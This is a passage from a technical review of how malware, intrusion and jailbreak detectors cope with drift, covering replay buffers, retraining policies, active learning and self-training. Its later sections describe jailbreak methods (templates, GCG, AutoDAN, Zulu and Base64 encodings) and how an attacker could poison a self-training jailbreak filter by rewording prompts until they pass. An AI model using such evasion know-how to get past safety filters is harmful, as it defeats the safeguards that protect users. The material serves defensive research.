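| | All data so far | 85.2% | 2.91% |

On ELSA with the simpler network, the penalty removed two thirds of the negative flips with almost no loss in detection, and false alarms also fell. On TESSERACT, however, the penalty prevented about 117 new misses per 10,000 malware samples at an average update but increased total misses by about 360. With the deeper network, total misses rose by over 1,200.

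Replaying only 200 stored apps reduced negative flips less than the penalty did, to 2.76% on ELSA and 2.28% on TESSERACT, but it didn't cause the same loss of detection on TESSERACT. Combining the penalty with a buffer of up to 1,000 apps nearly halved the flips compared with the penalty alone. Training on all data was better than the penalty on both measures in two of the three cases, and nearly equal on flips in the other. A team that can retrain on all data therefore has little reason to use the penalty.

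### Old data and future malware

Replay helps a detector stay accurate on malware it was trained on earlier, but doesn't necessarily help it with malware that appears later. Ghiani and colleagues measured this by testing each version of the detector on apps from the current and all later periods. On ELSA, training on the full history gave an average F1 of 82.7%, the same as training on new data only. On TESSERACT, the full history gave 75.8% and new data only gave 75.1%. The full history helped more on past and current TESSERACT apps, where it raised F1 from 88.8% to 93.9%.

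The penalty hurt detection on later TESSERACT apps, where the share of malware caught fell from 70.8% to 61.9%. *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) similarly warns that retaining outdated knowledge can make a detector slower to adapt. Replay therefore mainly protects against old threats that return, and its value depends on how often they do. The Android families that nearly vanished in 2017 and came back in 2019 suggest that old threats return on a large scale.

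Tests with new families at every update exaggerate how much a detector would forget in practice. On EMBER's families, training without replay gives accuracy 60 points lower than full retraining. In the monthly test on the same year of files, the gap is about three points. It is smaller partly because separating malware from benign files is an easier task, and partly because old families recur in the monthly data, with 60% of January's families appearing again in February. The monthly tests use held-out files from months on which the network has already trained, so their 93–96% accuracy doesn't measure how well it would classify the next month's files.

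*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) tested how detectors handle attacks that return, using measurements from a laboratory fibre-optic network under six attacks, such as jamming signals and rapid squeezing of the fibre. The attacks came one after another and then all came back, in 100 different orders. A detector that never updated still recognised the attack from its training data but not the others. A detector that updated on every batch of 100 measurements learned each attack but lost accuracy again when an old one returned.

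When accuracy on a batch fell below 90%, the method replaced benign measurements with stored attack samples until attacks made up half the batch. The detector then recovered an average of 13.5 batches (1,350 measurements) sooner. Its accuracy still dropped each time attacks returned, because the old samples came back into training only after the detector had begun to fail.

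## How should a drift alarm change the buffer and the retraining schedule?

When its accuracy fell, Knapińska and Furdek's detector trained again on stored attacks, which helped because those attacks had come back. After concept drift, stored examples can do harm. Suppose a malware detector's buffer holds 20 harmless apps that use Android's accessibility service and draw over other apps, and then most new apps with those two features turn out to be banking trojans. Replaying the 20 stored apps would work against the new labels by training the detector to pass such apps. After an alarm, an operator therefore has to decide which stored examples to replace, and whether to retrain at once or at the next scheduled update.

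Reservoir sampling alone replaces outdated examples too slowly after drift. After a million events, the next 10,000 overwrite only about 1% of the buffer, so even if all of them show the new behaviour, about 99% of the stored examples still show the old one.

### Adaptive Memory Realignment

Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, replace stored examples only for the classes that have drifted. Their method, AMR, has five steps:

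1. Find a class that the classifier already knows and that appears again in the new data.
2. Run the stored and new examples of that class through a fixed, pretrained network and compute the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the network is unsure.
3. Compare the two sets of entropies with a KS test.
4. If they differ at the 5% level, delete every stored example of the class.
5. Refill those slots with new labelled examples and train on the new data and the buffer together.

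The argument for deleting everything rests on gradients. Let g_new and g_old be the gradients on the new and old versions of a class, and α the share of its slots that hold new examples. Training then follows

$$(1+\alpha)\,g_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5, so they partly oppose each other. With an unedited buffer, the combined gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with g_new. Refilling half the slots raises this to 0.94, and refilling all of them raises it to 1. Replacing the whole buffer is best for learning the new version, but replacing half gives most of the benefit. The calculation does not measure how well the classifier still recognises the old version, which a malware detector may need to do.

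Ashrafee and colleagues tested AMR on image benchmarks in which known classes reappeared with their pixels rearranged. Rearranging the pixels changes an image but not its correct label, so the benchmarks test input shift, although the paper calls it concept drift. The table gives final accuracy for plain replay with a buffer of 5,000 images. Full relearning trains on a complete labelled set of the drifted classes.

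| Images | Drifts | Accuracy without drift | No response | AMR | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 80.6% | 58.8% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 66.2% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 22.9% | 11.0% | 24.1% | 22.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 9.9% | 7.1% | 8.6% | 9.4% |

AMR comes close to full relearning or beats it in all four rows. On Fashion-MNIST it also beats the result without drift, so some of the gain probably comes from seeing fresh examples of old classes. None of the strategies adds fresh examples while keeping the old ones, so the experiment can't show how much deleting the old ones contributes.

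Stale examples did more damage in large buffers. With no response to drift, plain replay on CIFAR-10 lost 5 points after two drifts with 500 stored images and 30 points with 5,000. But AMR is less reliable with small buffers. On Tiny-ImageNet with 500 images and two drifts, Strong Experience Replay scored 10.7% with no response and 7.3% with AMR.

Ashrafee and colleagues report savings of orders of magnitude in labels and computing, but the saving in labels depends on the size of the buffer. When four CIFAR-10 classes drift, full relearning needs 20,000 labels, since each class has 5,000 training images. AMR needs at most one label per buffer slot, which is 40 times fewer with 500 slots but only four times fewer with 5,000. The KS test also needs the class of each new example before it can raise an alarm, and identifying a malware family may take an analyst.

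Natural drift was harder to detect. On photographs from 2004 to 2014, the entropy test found about half of the shifts, while MMD on image features found nearly all. With plain replay, AMR beat full relearning, 51.5% to 47.5%, but with another replay method it lost, 53.0% to 59.3%. The later photographs had replaced the earlier ones in the test set, so forgetting the earlier ones did not lower the score.

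In a malware buffer with 20 slots per family, the KS test would have little power. Even with unlimited new samples, it would reliably detect drift only if the gap between the two distributions reached about 0.3. Across 50 families, it would also flag two or three by chance at every update, which would use up about 50 labels. A bigger danger arises when a family gains a new variant while the old one still circulates, because AMR would delete all examples of the old variant. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge that full replacement can discard versions of a class that still matter.

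### SSF and traffic that has gone quiet

*Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* presents SSF, which also uses a KS test for the alarm, comparing the classifier's scores on the stored flows with its scores on the new, unlabelled ones. SSF then uses KL divergence to choose samples.

SSF first looks for a subset of stored flows whose score histogram resembles that of the new traffic. It gives each stored flow a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce

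$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new traffic}\,\|\,\text{selected old flows})$$

SSF treats flows with a weight of at least 0.5 as representative. It then keeps that selection fixed and adds new flows to reduce the divergence further, mostly flows whose scores are rare among the stored ones. OWAD, Han and colleagues' system, combines old and new samples in a similar way.

Without an alarm, SSF replaces as many stored flows as analysts can label, and penalises the new network for outputs that differ from the old one's. After an alarm, it drops that penalty and discards every stored flow that isn't representative. Analysts label some of the replacements, and the classifier labels the rest. If SSF discards 1,000 flows and analysts can label 50, the other 950 replacements carry the classifier's labels, including any mistakes.

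The table shows results with labels for 1% of new traffic. The two middle rows remove one part of SSF at a time.

| Method | NSL-KDD accuracy | Attacks missed | UNSW-NB15 accuracy | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSF | 90.5% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 6.1% |
| SSF without extra discarding | 89.1% | 9.7% | 89.3% | 4.5% |
| SSF with random selection | 87.8% | 13.1% | 86.6% | 3.6% |
| Replay with reservoir sampling | 86.5% | 15.4% | 83.7% | 1.8% |
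| No updates | 84.5% | 16.6% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

Selecting samples improves accuracy more than discarding them does. Discarding raises accuracy by 1.4 points on NSL-KDD, where it also reduces missed attacks, and by 1.0 point on UNSW-NB15, where it increases them. On UNSW-NB15, SSF beats the other methods in the table only because it raises fewer false alarms. The reported figures imply that SSF still flags about 15% of benign traffic on NSL-KDD and 14% on UNSW-NB15, which is far too much for a busy network.

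SSF treats a change in scores as a change in the correct labels, but pure concept drift changes the labels while leaving the scores unchanged. The discarding rule has a related flaw. When an attack disappears from current traffic, its stored examples look unrepresentative, and SSF may delete them unless current flows happen to have similar scores. The tests don't reintroduce old attacks, so they don't measure this risk.

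### Telling wrong examples from old ones

AMR and SSF both discard examples that no longer resemble current data, but neither checks whether the stored labels have become misleading. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) describe a measure that comes closer to doing this. For each feature, they test whether high values go with malware, with benign files or with neither, first in the training data and then in later labelled data. A feature scores 1 if its high values go with the same class in both datasets, −1 if they switch class or go with a class in only one dataset, and 0 if they go with neither class in either dataset. The stability score is the average over all features.

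If six of ten features keep their direction, one reverses, two lose theirs and one never had a direction, the stability score is 0.3. The reversed feature is the most useful result for editing the buffer, because stored examples that depend on it may now train the classifier to give the wrong answer. Analysts would still have to check those examples, since a change in the mix of malware families can also reverse a feature.

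A sliding window avoids such checks by dropping the oldest samples, whatever they contain. Minnei and colleagues point out that this stops old samples from outnumbering new ones, but they kept the full history in their experiments because the dataset was small enough. Keeping the history is also safer for a detector that has to recognise returning malware.

### Resetting the model instead of the buffer

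*RDumb++* (January 2026) resets the model when KL divergence raises a drift alarm. It is for image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs by making their own predictions more confident, which can make them confidently wrong over a long stream. To prevent this, an earlier method, RDumb, restored the original model at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps.

*RDumb++* standardises the divergence D_t of each prediction from the running reference by its running mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t:

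$$z_t = \frac{|D_t-\mu_t|}{\sigma_t}$$

If the running mean of the divergence is 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.04, a divergence of 0.22 has a z-score of 3. This triggers a reset because it exceeds 2.5, the threshold that worked best in the tests. A full reset restores the original weights, and a soft reset moves the current weights part of the way back to them. Because the running mean adapts to recent inputs, slow drift may never produce a high z-score.

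The tests covered nine streams of a million images with changing corruptions, such as fog and snow. Average accuracy was 16.8% without adaptation, 41.6% with scheduled resets and 43.8% with full resets after a KL alarm. The alarm's advantage over the schedule was largest, at 5.3 points, when corruptions changed fastest, and only 0.3 points when they changed slowest. Soft resets after a KL alarm did no better on average than scheduled resets.

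These results provide little evidence about malware or network traffic, because a corrupted image keeps its correct label and the original model is safe to return to. A security classifier that returned to its original weights would lose everything it had learned about newer attacks. For security classifiers, a reset is more useful for undoing a bad update.

### Fixed schedules against alarms

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three retraining policies on 23,190 Android malware samples from five families. They put each family's samples in time order, split them into batches of 50 and trained classifiers to tell that family from another one. Each model trained on 30 samples from a batch and 30 from the other family. Under the static policy, they used the first model for all later batches. Under the periodic policy, they trained a new model for every batch, and under the triggered policy,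 only for batches with an alarm.

They tested three alarms. The clustering alarm groups the samples from two neighbouring batches and goes off when the separation between clusters changes too much from one pair of batches to the next. The one-class alarm uses a support vector machine to learn the region where most of a batch's samples lie, and goes off when the ratio of outliers to other samples changes. The third alarm compares neighbouring batches using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The table gives averages for a neural network, with a mid-range setting for each alarm.

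| Scenario | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5% | All |
| Triggered, MMD | 93.8% | 69% |
| Triggered, clustering | 94.8% | 58% |
| Triggered, one-class | 94.9% | 65% |
| Periodic | 96.7% | None |

A family has 92 batches on average, so the one-class alarm leads to roughly 32 retrainings instead of 92, but the classifier makes about 50% more errors. The study doesn't test retraining on every third batch, which would require about as many retrainings. So the results show that fewer retrainings can be enough, but not that the alarms come at good times to retrain.

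The accuracy figures are also optimistic, because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples and chose the alarm settings from results on the same data. Telling two malware families apart is also a different task from telling malware from benign apps.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) gave schedules and alarms the same maximum number of retrainings, between 5 and 20 per stream. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other applied ADWIN to the errors. The table gives accuracy after the drift began for a linear classifier that was not updated between retrainings. LUFlow is a collection of benign and malicious network traffic.

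| Policy | Synthetic, abrupt | Synthetic, gradual | Synthetic, recurring | LUFlow, abrupt | LUFlow, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

Retraining on a schedule clearly worked better than retraining on alarms, except under recurring drift, where the alarms' advantage was too small to rule out chance. The error threshold often reacted to noise. When retraining was quick, the threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. ADWIN triggered too few, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift. Retraining soon after an alarm may also use mostly old data, because the buffer of recent examples hasn't filled with new ones yet.

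Slow releases can also cause a classifier to miss scheduled retrainings. In one setting, the schedule called for a new model every 500 steps, but training and deployment took 520. A retraining couldn't start while another was under way, so the classifier skipped every second one and got about ten updates instead of 20.

When the classifier also learned from every labelled input as it arrived, the choice of policy hardly mattered. On LUFlow, all policies, including never retraining, scored between 95.7% and 96.2%. Learning this way requires an immediate correct label for every input, which security teams rarely have. The drift in these experiments was also unusually severe. Without any updates, accuracy on LUFlow fell to 28.7%, well below guessing, probably because Dasari had added artificial drift to the real traffic.

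The results of the malware study and Dasari's experiments thus agree more than their conclusions suggest. Regular retraining was more accurate in most cases, and the argument for waiting for an alarm depends on the resources each retraining requires. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise reports a mean AUC of 0.661 with retraining in each of nine years and 0.641 with one or two retrainings after alarms.

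Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the cost into a formula. If one retraining costs c, one error costs e and the classifier handles N inputs between decisions, the relative cost is

$$\alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Suppose retraining costs $2,000, an error costs $5 and 100,000 files arrive between decisions. Then α is 0.004, so retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by more than 0.4 percentage points for one period, or by more than 0.1 points for four periods. A security team would set separate costs for missed attacks and false alarms.

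A drift detector doesn't take the cost of retraining into account. On electricity-price data, Regol and colleagues found that the best possible schedule never retrained the model when the retraining cost was high, and retrained it 5.6 times on average when the cost was low. The drift detector ADWIN, at the stricter of two settings, averaged 1.0 retrainings in both cases. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible replacements, then compares the total costs. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, though none of these involved malware or network attacks.

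### An illustrative decision rule

The following rule is an untested illustration with invented numbers. It combines a monthly update with the option of an extra one after an alarm, which Dasari suggests for future work. The detector receives 10,000 Android apps a week, about 10% of them malware, and it missed 10% of malware at release.

1. **KL alarm.** Each week, the software computes KL(current‖reference) over 11 score bins, with one bin edge at the alert threshold. For independent apps and a known reference, noise alone exceeds 0.0012 in 1% of weeks. The team sets the limit at 0.01 to ignore trivial shifts. This week's value is 0.03.
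2. **Audit sample.** Analysts label 400 random apps, as they also do every month without an alarm. Of the 40 that are malware, the detector missed 12. If it still missed only 10%, the chance of 12 or more misses would be below one in 2,000.
3. **Cost check.** A miss rate of 30% lets through about 200 more malicious apps a week. If an update could prevent half of these and the next one is three weeks away, updating now would stop about 300. The team goes ahead if that is worth more than the cost of training and testing.
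4. **Buffer edit.** Analysts look for stored examples that share features with the missed malware but carry the opposite label, and remove those that now mislead the detector. If a known family has a new variant, they give it ten of the family's 20 slots. Families absent from recent traffic keep all their slots.
5. **Release test.** Engineers compare the old and new versions on recent labelled apps that they kept out of training and on an archive of 5,000 old malware samples. They release the new version only if it catches more recent malware, flags no more benign apps and loses at most 25 archived samples that the old version caught.

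The alarm and the audit can disagree, and each combination calls for a different response:

| KL alarm | Audit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No decline | Wait for the monthly update |
| Yes | No decline | Keep the model and add a second reference window for the new traffic |
| No | Decline | Suspect concept drift or a rare new attack, check stored labels, then do the cost check |
| Yes | Decline | Do the cost check, then edit the buffer and retrain if it passes |

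If the new version misclassifies too many archived samples that the old version classified correctly, engineers can add examples of the affected families to the buffer and train again. The next test needs different archived samples, because the new version could have memorised the ones they added. The old version stays in service until a replacement passes, and engineers keep a copy afterwards in case the update causes problems that the tests missed.

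## Where do labels for new attacks come from?

A team that reviews 80 apps a day would need a full working week to audit the 400 apps in the example. Labeling takes this long because, as *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains, experts must either take new malware apart by hand or run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. A sandbox run can take five minutes or more per file, according to Saul and colleagues. At five minutes each, 10,000 new apps a day would require about 35 sandboxes running around the clock.

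Labels also arrive late. Alam and colleagues describe long sandbox queues and even longer waits for human analysts. If 50 files from a new malware family arrive each day and labels take ten days, the classifier must classify 500 of those files before the first label arrives.

Antivirus verdicts are easier to get, and most of the Android studies rely on them. *DRMD*, for example, labels an app as malware if at least four VirusTotal engines flag it. But verdicts can change as vendors study a file and update their engines. Under that threshold, if two engines flag a trojan on its first day and six flag it a month later, its label changes from benign to malware. An early label can therefore put a trojan into the replay buffer as a benign example. Operators can catch such errors by looking up stored files again before each model update. Researchers who label a dataset years later avoid most of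 these errors, so they test with better labels than an operator has in the first weeks.

### Choosing what analysts label

Active learning uses the available labels on the files most likely to improve the classifier. Each month, software ranks the new files, analysts label those at the top, and engineers retrain the classifier. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tested this cycle on apps from 2012 to 2018. A classifier trained only on the 2012 apps missed an average of 38% of later malware. With 200 new labels a month, the best earlier selection method reduced this to 14%. Their own method reduced it to 9% and also cut the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%.

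CADE tends to place new malware families among benign apps. It pushes two malware families as far apart as it pushes malware and benign apps. Chen and colleagues address this by training the network to put samples of the same family as close together as possible, keep different malware families within a distance m of each other, and push malware and benign apps at least 2m apart. A new family is then more likely to be placed near other malware.

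The software ranks apps by how poorly their distances from training samples fit their predicted labels. Suppose the classifier labels an app benign, but the app lies only 0.5m from several malware samples. Benign apps should be at least 2m away, so the app gets a high uncertainty score and goes to an analyst. In one case, this score selected samples that the baseline method had not, from the family responsible for most of the missed malware. However, the method requires more work from analysts, who have to name each sample's family as well as say whether it is malicious.

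Simpler methods have since done better with fewer labels. Alam and colleagues had analysts label the 50 apps a month about which XGBoost, the decision-tree model, was least certain. This gave an F1 of 81.3% on apps from 2020–2021, compared with 68.5% for Chen and colleagues' method. On apps from 2013–2018, the figures were 88.7% and 86.7%. *SEED* (2026), which also learns from unlabelled files, beat CADE on every dataset with 50 to 250 labels a month.

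Minnei and colleagues compared selection methods on Android apps from 2020–2022 and Windows files from 2017–2018. The table shows the share of malware that a random forest caught at a 1% false positive rate, with labels for 1% or 10% of each new batch.

| Selection | Android, 1% | Android, 10% | Windows, 1% | Windows, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.9% | 71.9% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Random | 71.6% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 79.0% |
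| Most uncertain | 72.5% | 79.3% | 59.4% | 85.5% |
| CoreSet | 69.1% | 76.7% | 55.7% | 73.2% |
| BADGE | 74.4% | 80.6% | 69.0% | 84.8% |
| All files labelled | 83.1% | 83.1% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

BADGE selects files that are both uncertain and different from one another. It multiplies each file's features by the gap between the predicted probability and the predicted label, so a file at 60% gets a vector 40 times as long as a similar file at 99%. It then chooses files whose vectors are far apart. CoreSet selects files only by their distance from those already chosen, so it probably picks many outliers. Choosing by uncertainty alone did worse than choosing at random on Windows at 1%, perhaps because many of the least certain files resembled one another.

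Minnei and colleagues conclude that labelling 10% of files can replace labelling everything. For the Android data, that is about 460 labels a month, or six days' work at 80 reviews a day. The Windows data would need roughly 6,000 a month, which would take the same team 75 days. That team could only label about 1% of the Windows files, and at that level even BADGE caught 18 points less malware than full labelling did.

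### Letting the classifier label its own data

Self-training adds the classifier's confident predictions to its training data as if they were true labels. It can work if the data changes slowly. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that rotate around a common centre. Suppose the groups turn by 30 degrees a month and are compact enough that each is still on its own side of the old boundary after a month. The predicted labels are then correct, and retraining turns the boundary by 30 degrees too. The updated classifier still labels every point correctly after six months, when the groups have swapped places and the original classifier would get them all wrong. If the groups had swapped places in a single month, self-training would have learned every label the wrong way round.

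Real data is less tidy, and a classifier that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them. Alam and colleagues cite DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself this way. Its accuracy suddenly collapsed in a later test with a realistic share of malware.

Their method, ADAPT, tries to prevent this by using separate confidence thresholds for malware and benign apps. Each month it adjusts a class's base threshold τ towards μ, the average confidence of the current predictions for that class:

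$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau$$

With a base threshold of 0.70 and λ = 0.5, an average confidence of 0.80 gives a threshold of 0.75. If average confidence falls to 0.65, the threshold falls to 0.675, so the system can still learn from malware that has begun to look unfamiliar. On one Android dataset, the best base thresholds were 0.96–0.98 for benign apps and 0.63–0.70 for malware. The high benign threshold keeps disguised malware from entering the training data as benign, but more benign apps are mislabelled as malware because the malware threshold is low. These errors became more common after about four years.

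ADAPT also creates altered copies of its training samples by swapping in feature values from other samples of the same class, and it blends pairs of samples to make the model less overconfident. *CITADEL* (2025) similarly flips or masks features in unlabelled files, but it also uses labels from analysts.

The table gives the F1 of XGBoost on the two Android datasets.

| Training | Apps from 2020–2021 | Apps from 2013–2018 |
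|---|---|---|
| No updates | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| ADAPT, no new labels | 57.1% | 73.2% |
| 50 random labels a month | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 50 most uncertain apps a month | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| 50 most uncertain apps, plus ADAPT | 81.7% | 89.4% |
| True labels for all new apps | 68.3% | 85.5% |

ADAPT helps when there are no new labels, but it still missed 57% of the malware from 2020–2021. Fifty well-chosen labels a month helped far more, and adding ADAPT to them raised F1 by less than a point. The last row looks too low, since it should include everything analysts labelled in the rows above. The experiments must have differed in other settings, so that row is not a reliable upper limit.

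The best version of ADAPT improved on the best fixed model by about one point or less on two Windows datasets and one PDF dataset, where accuracy had barely declined. Minnei and colleagues got worse results with simpler self-training. On their Windows files, the model caught 57% of malware without retraining, but only 47–52% when retrained with predicted labels alone. Predicted labels helped only after analysts had labelled 1–2% of the batch and engineers had retrained the model on those labels. The partly updated model then made fewer mistakes when it labelled the rest.

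### An agent that can decline to decide

Active learning usually runs once a month, selecting files for analysts to label after the classifier has made its predictions. *DRMD* instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent, which adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards. The agent classifies each app as benign or malware, or rejects it and sends it to an analyst, whose label then helps retrain the agent. Unlike conformal rejection, this method learns when to reject an app.

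Malware makes up about 10% of the apps, so the reward gives it ten times the weight of benign apps. A further factor gives more weight to recent apps. Suppose that factor is 1 and the agent leans towards "benign". Leaving out a small fixed cost for rejection, the rewards are:

| Correct label | Answer "benign" | Answer "malware" | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | −10 | +10 | +1 |
| Benign | +1 | −1 | −10 |

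In both rows, answering "malware" gets a higher reward than rejecting, even though the reward is meant to favour rejection when the agent would otherwise be wrong. When the agent leans towards "malware", the opposite answer likewise gets a higher reward than rejecting, so an agent that maximised this reward perfectly would never reject anything. The trained agent does reject apps, probably because its training only approximates the best policy.

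That may be why the number of rejections varied so much. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, agents that learned only from rejected apps rejected between 3 and 947 a month, depending on the dataset, the features and the rejection cost. Three labels a month are too few to keep up with drift, and 947 would take a team that reviews 80 apps a day almost 12 days. The preprint's remedy is to label a fixed number of apps, adding the most uncertain ones when the agent rejects too few and dropping some when it rejects too many.

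The published version of *DRMD* reports that the agent's area under time was on average 8.66 points higher than the best baseline's without the reject action and 10.90 points higher with it. In the preprint, the gains were largest with a small feature set on which the baselines performed very poorly. With the larger Drebin feature set and 400 labels a month, the agent without rejection scored 1.8 points higher than the best baseline on one dataset and 8.2 points lower on the other.

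### Detectors that need fewer new labels

Saul and colleagues try to avoid monthly labels by using features that change more slowly. In their system, Trident, the language model Gemini reads sandbox reports of labelled malware and writes detection rules for suspicious behaviour. The system discards rules that fail to run properly or match a benign file from the training month, leaving 8,648 of 13,998. Trident then classifies files by majority vote. The rules and a decision-tree model on static features vote first, and if they disagree, Trident adds Gemini's own reading of the sandbox report as a third vote.

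Over the following year of BODMAS files, Trident caught 96.4% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.03%. A decision-tree model that received labels for another 1% of files each month caught 95.8%, with a false positive rate of 0.08%. Malware authors can easily change a file's static features, but finding a new way to hide files or survive a restart is harder.

Gemini may have seen these files in training, since they date from 2019 and 2020. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the rule-writing with malware from 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of held-out samples, almost the same as the 94.2% for rules alone on BODMAS, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the BODMAS result. But the held-out samples came from 2026 too, so this check doesn't test whether the rules keep working on later malware. Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, and malware that detects the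 sandbox can hide its behaviour.

### Self-training on jailbreaks

Self-training got its best result with jailbreak filters. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from real chat logs, but most of the jailbreaks were simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, they drew ten templates and filled each with a different harmful request. Half the draws favoured templates with the most net votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. About 900 more jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, after manual checks.

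They trained a three-billion-parameter version of Llama to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of labelled prompts. Without updates, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then let the detector label each week's prompts itself and retrained it on everything collected so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% without retraining. Retraining every week on human labels gave the same 0.3%.

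This success depended on a good start and frequent updates. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.1% in the first row and 0.3% in the others.

| Initial labels | Retraining | Fixed detector | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
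| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With only a week of initial labels, the detector makes more labeling mistakes and then trains on them. If updates are also far apart, the jailbreaks change more before the detector labels them, and nearly all the benefit of retraining disappears. With a full month of initial labels, however, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining when Piet and colleagues tested both on the last month of data.

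They also tried to save computing time by retraining the detector only on the half of the prompts it was less certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed without retraining. The classifier is likely to be wrong about uncertain examples, which makes them useful to label by hand but the worst ones for it to label itself.

Piet and colleagues attribute the good result to slow drift. The detector's confidence in new jailbreaks fell so gradually that it still labelled nearly all of them correctly at each update. The simulation probably helped too, because it draws 3,000 prompts from only 76 templates. Each template appears about 40 times on average, so new templates are rare. The dataset also leaves out jailbreaks that take several turns or work for only one request.

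Attackers in this dataset didn't try to evade the detector, and Piet and colleagues assume they don't know about it. An attacker who does know could poison the model through its own predicted labels by rewording a jailbreak until it passes. The detector would then label the jailbreak benign and train on that label, making the detector's next version more likely to pass it too.

The detector did badly on unfamiliar kinds of attack even when nobody was deliberately trying to evade it. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. Self-training on such prompts would mostly add attacks mislabelled as benign.

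### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues therefore add a second detector that tests what a prompt does. Active monitoring works in three steps:

1. An automatic filter selects prompts that led to a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates each prompt into a reusable template and the harmful request inside it.
3. The software puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each from a different category of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, it labels the template a jailbreak.

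The software checks whether the answers fall into different categories because, with a long role-playing prompt, the model may ignore the inserted request and answer the original one again. All ten answers then fall into the same category, and the software doesn't count the prompt as a general jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It did much better than the self-trained detector on the new automated attacks, catching 79% of the effective GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. It needs no training or human labels, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months.

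The method also found about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed. But a false positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic retraining. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the training set. Active monitoring waits for a harmful answer, so it finds an attack only after at least one attempt has succeeded.

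### Updates after unfamiliar prompts

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, update a filter whenever a prompt looks unfamiliar. The filter is a small GPT-2 model that learned from short prompts in plain language. For each new prompt, it computes an internal feature vector f and its Mahalanobis distance from the average vector μ_c of the safe prompts and of the unsafe ones:

$$d_c = \sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)}$$

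The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary together, so unusual combinations of features count as more distant than ordinary ones. If the smaller of a prompt's two distances exceeds that of 99% of training prompts, the prompt triggers an update. The update uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Yang, Fu and colleagues tested the trigger on ten kinds of jailbreak, such as requests in Zulu or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts. The filter then learned from the flagged prompts one at a time. It reached its best detection rate on a new kind of attack after a median of two updates, though the hardest kind took 38. Its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. Retraining all the weights worked as well on the attacks but reduced that F1 to 80%.

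These results make the task look easier than it is, because the update test used only jailbreaks that the trigger had flagged. It left out the attacks the trigger had missed, and every prompt that caused an update was an attack. The reported precision implies that the trigger also flags about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If attacks made up 0.1% of traffic, only about one flagged prompt in 38 would be an attack, so someone would have to label the flagged prompts before the filter could safely learn from them. The test also had no harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64, so the filter could have reached a perfect score by blocking everything in those forms.

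### Sangfor's guardrail

One commercial guardrail adds a human check at this point. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, uses to update its prompt and response filter. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor, so they are reporting on their own product.

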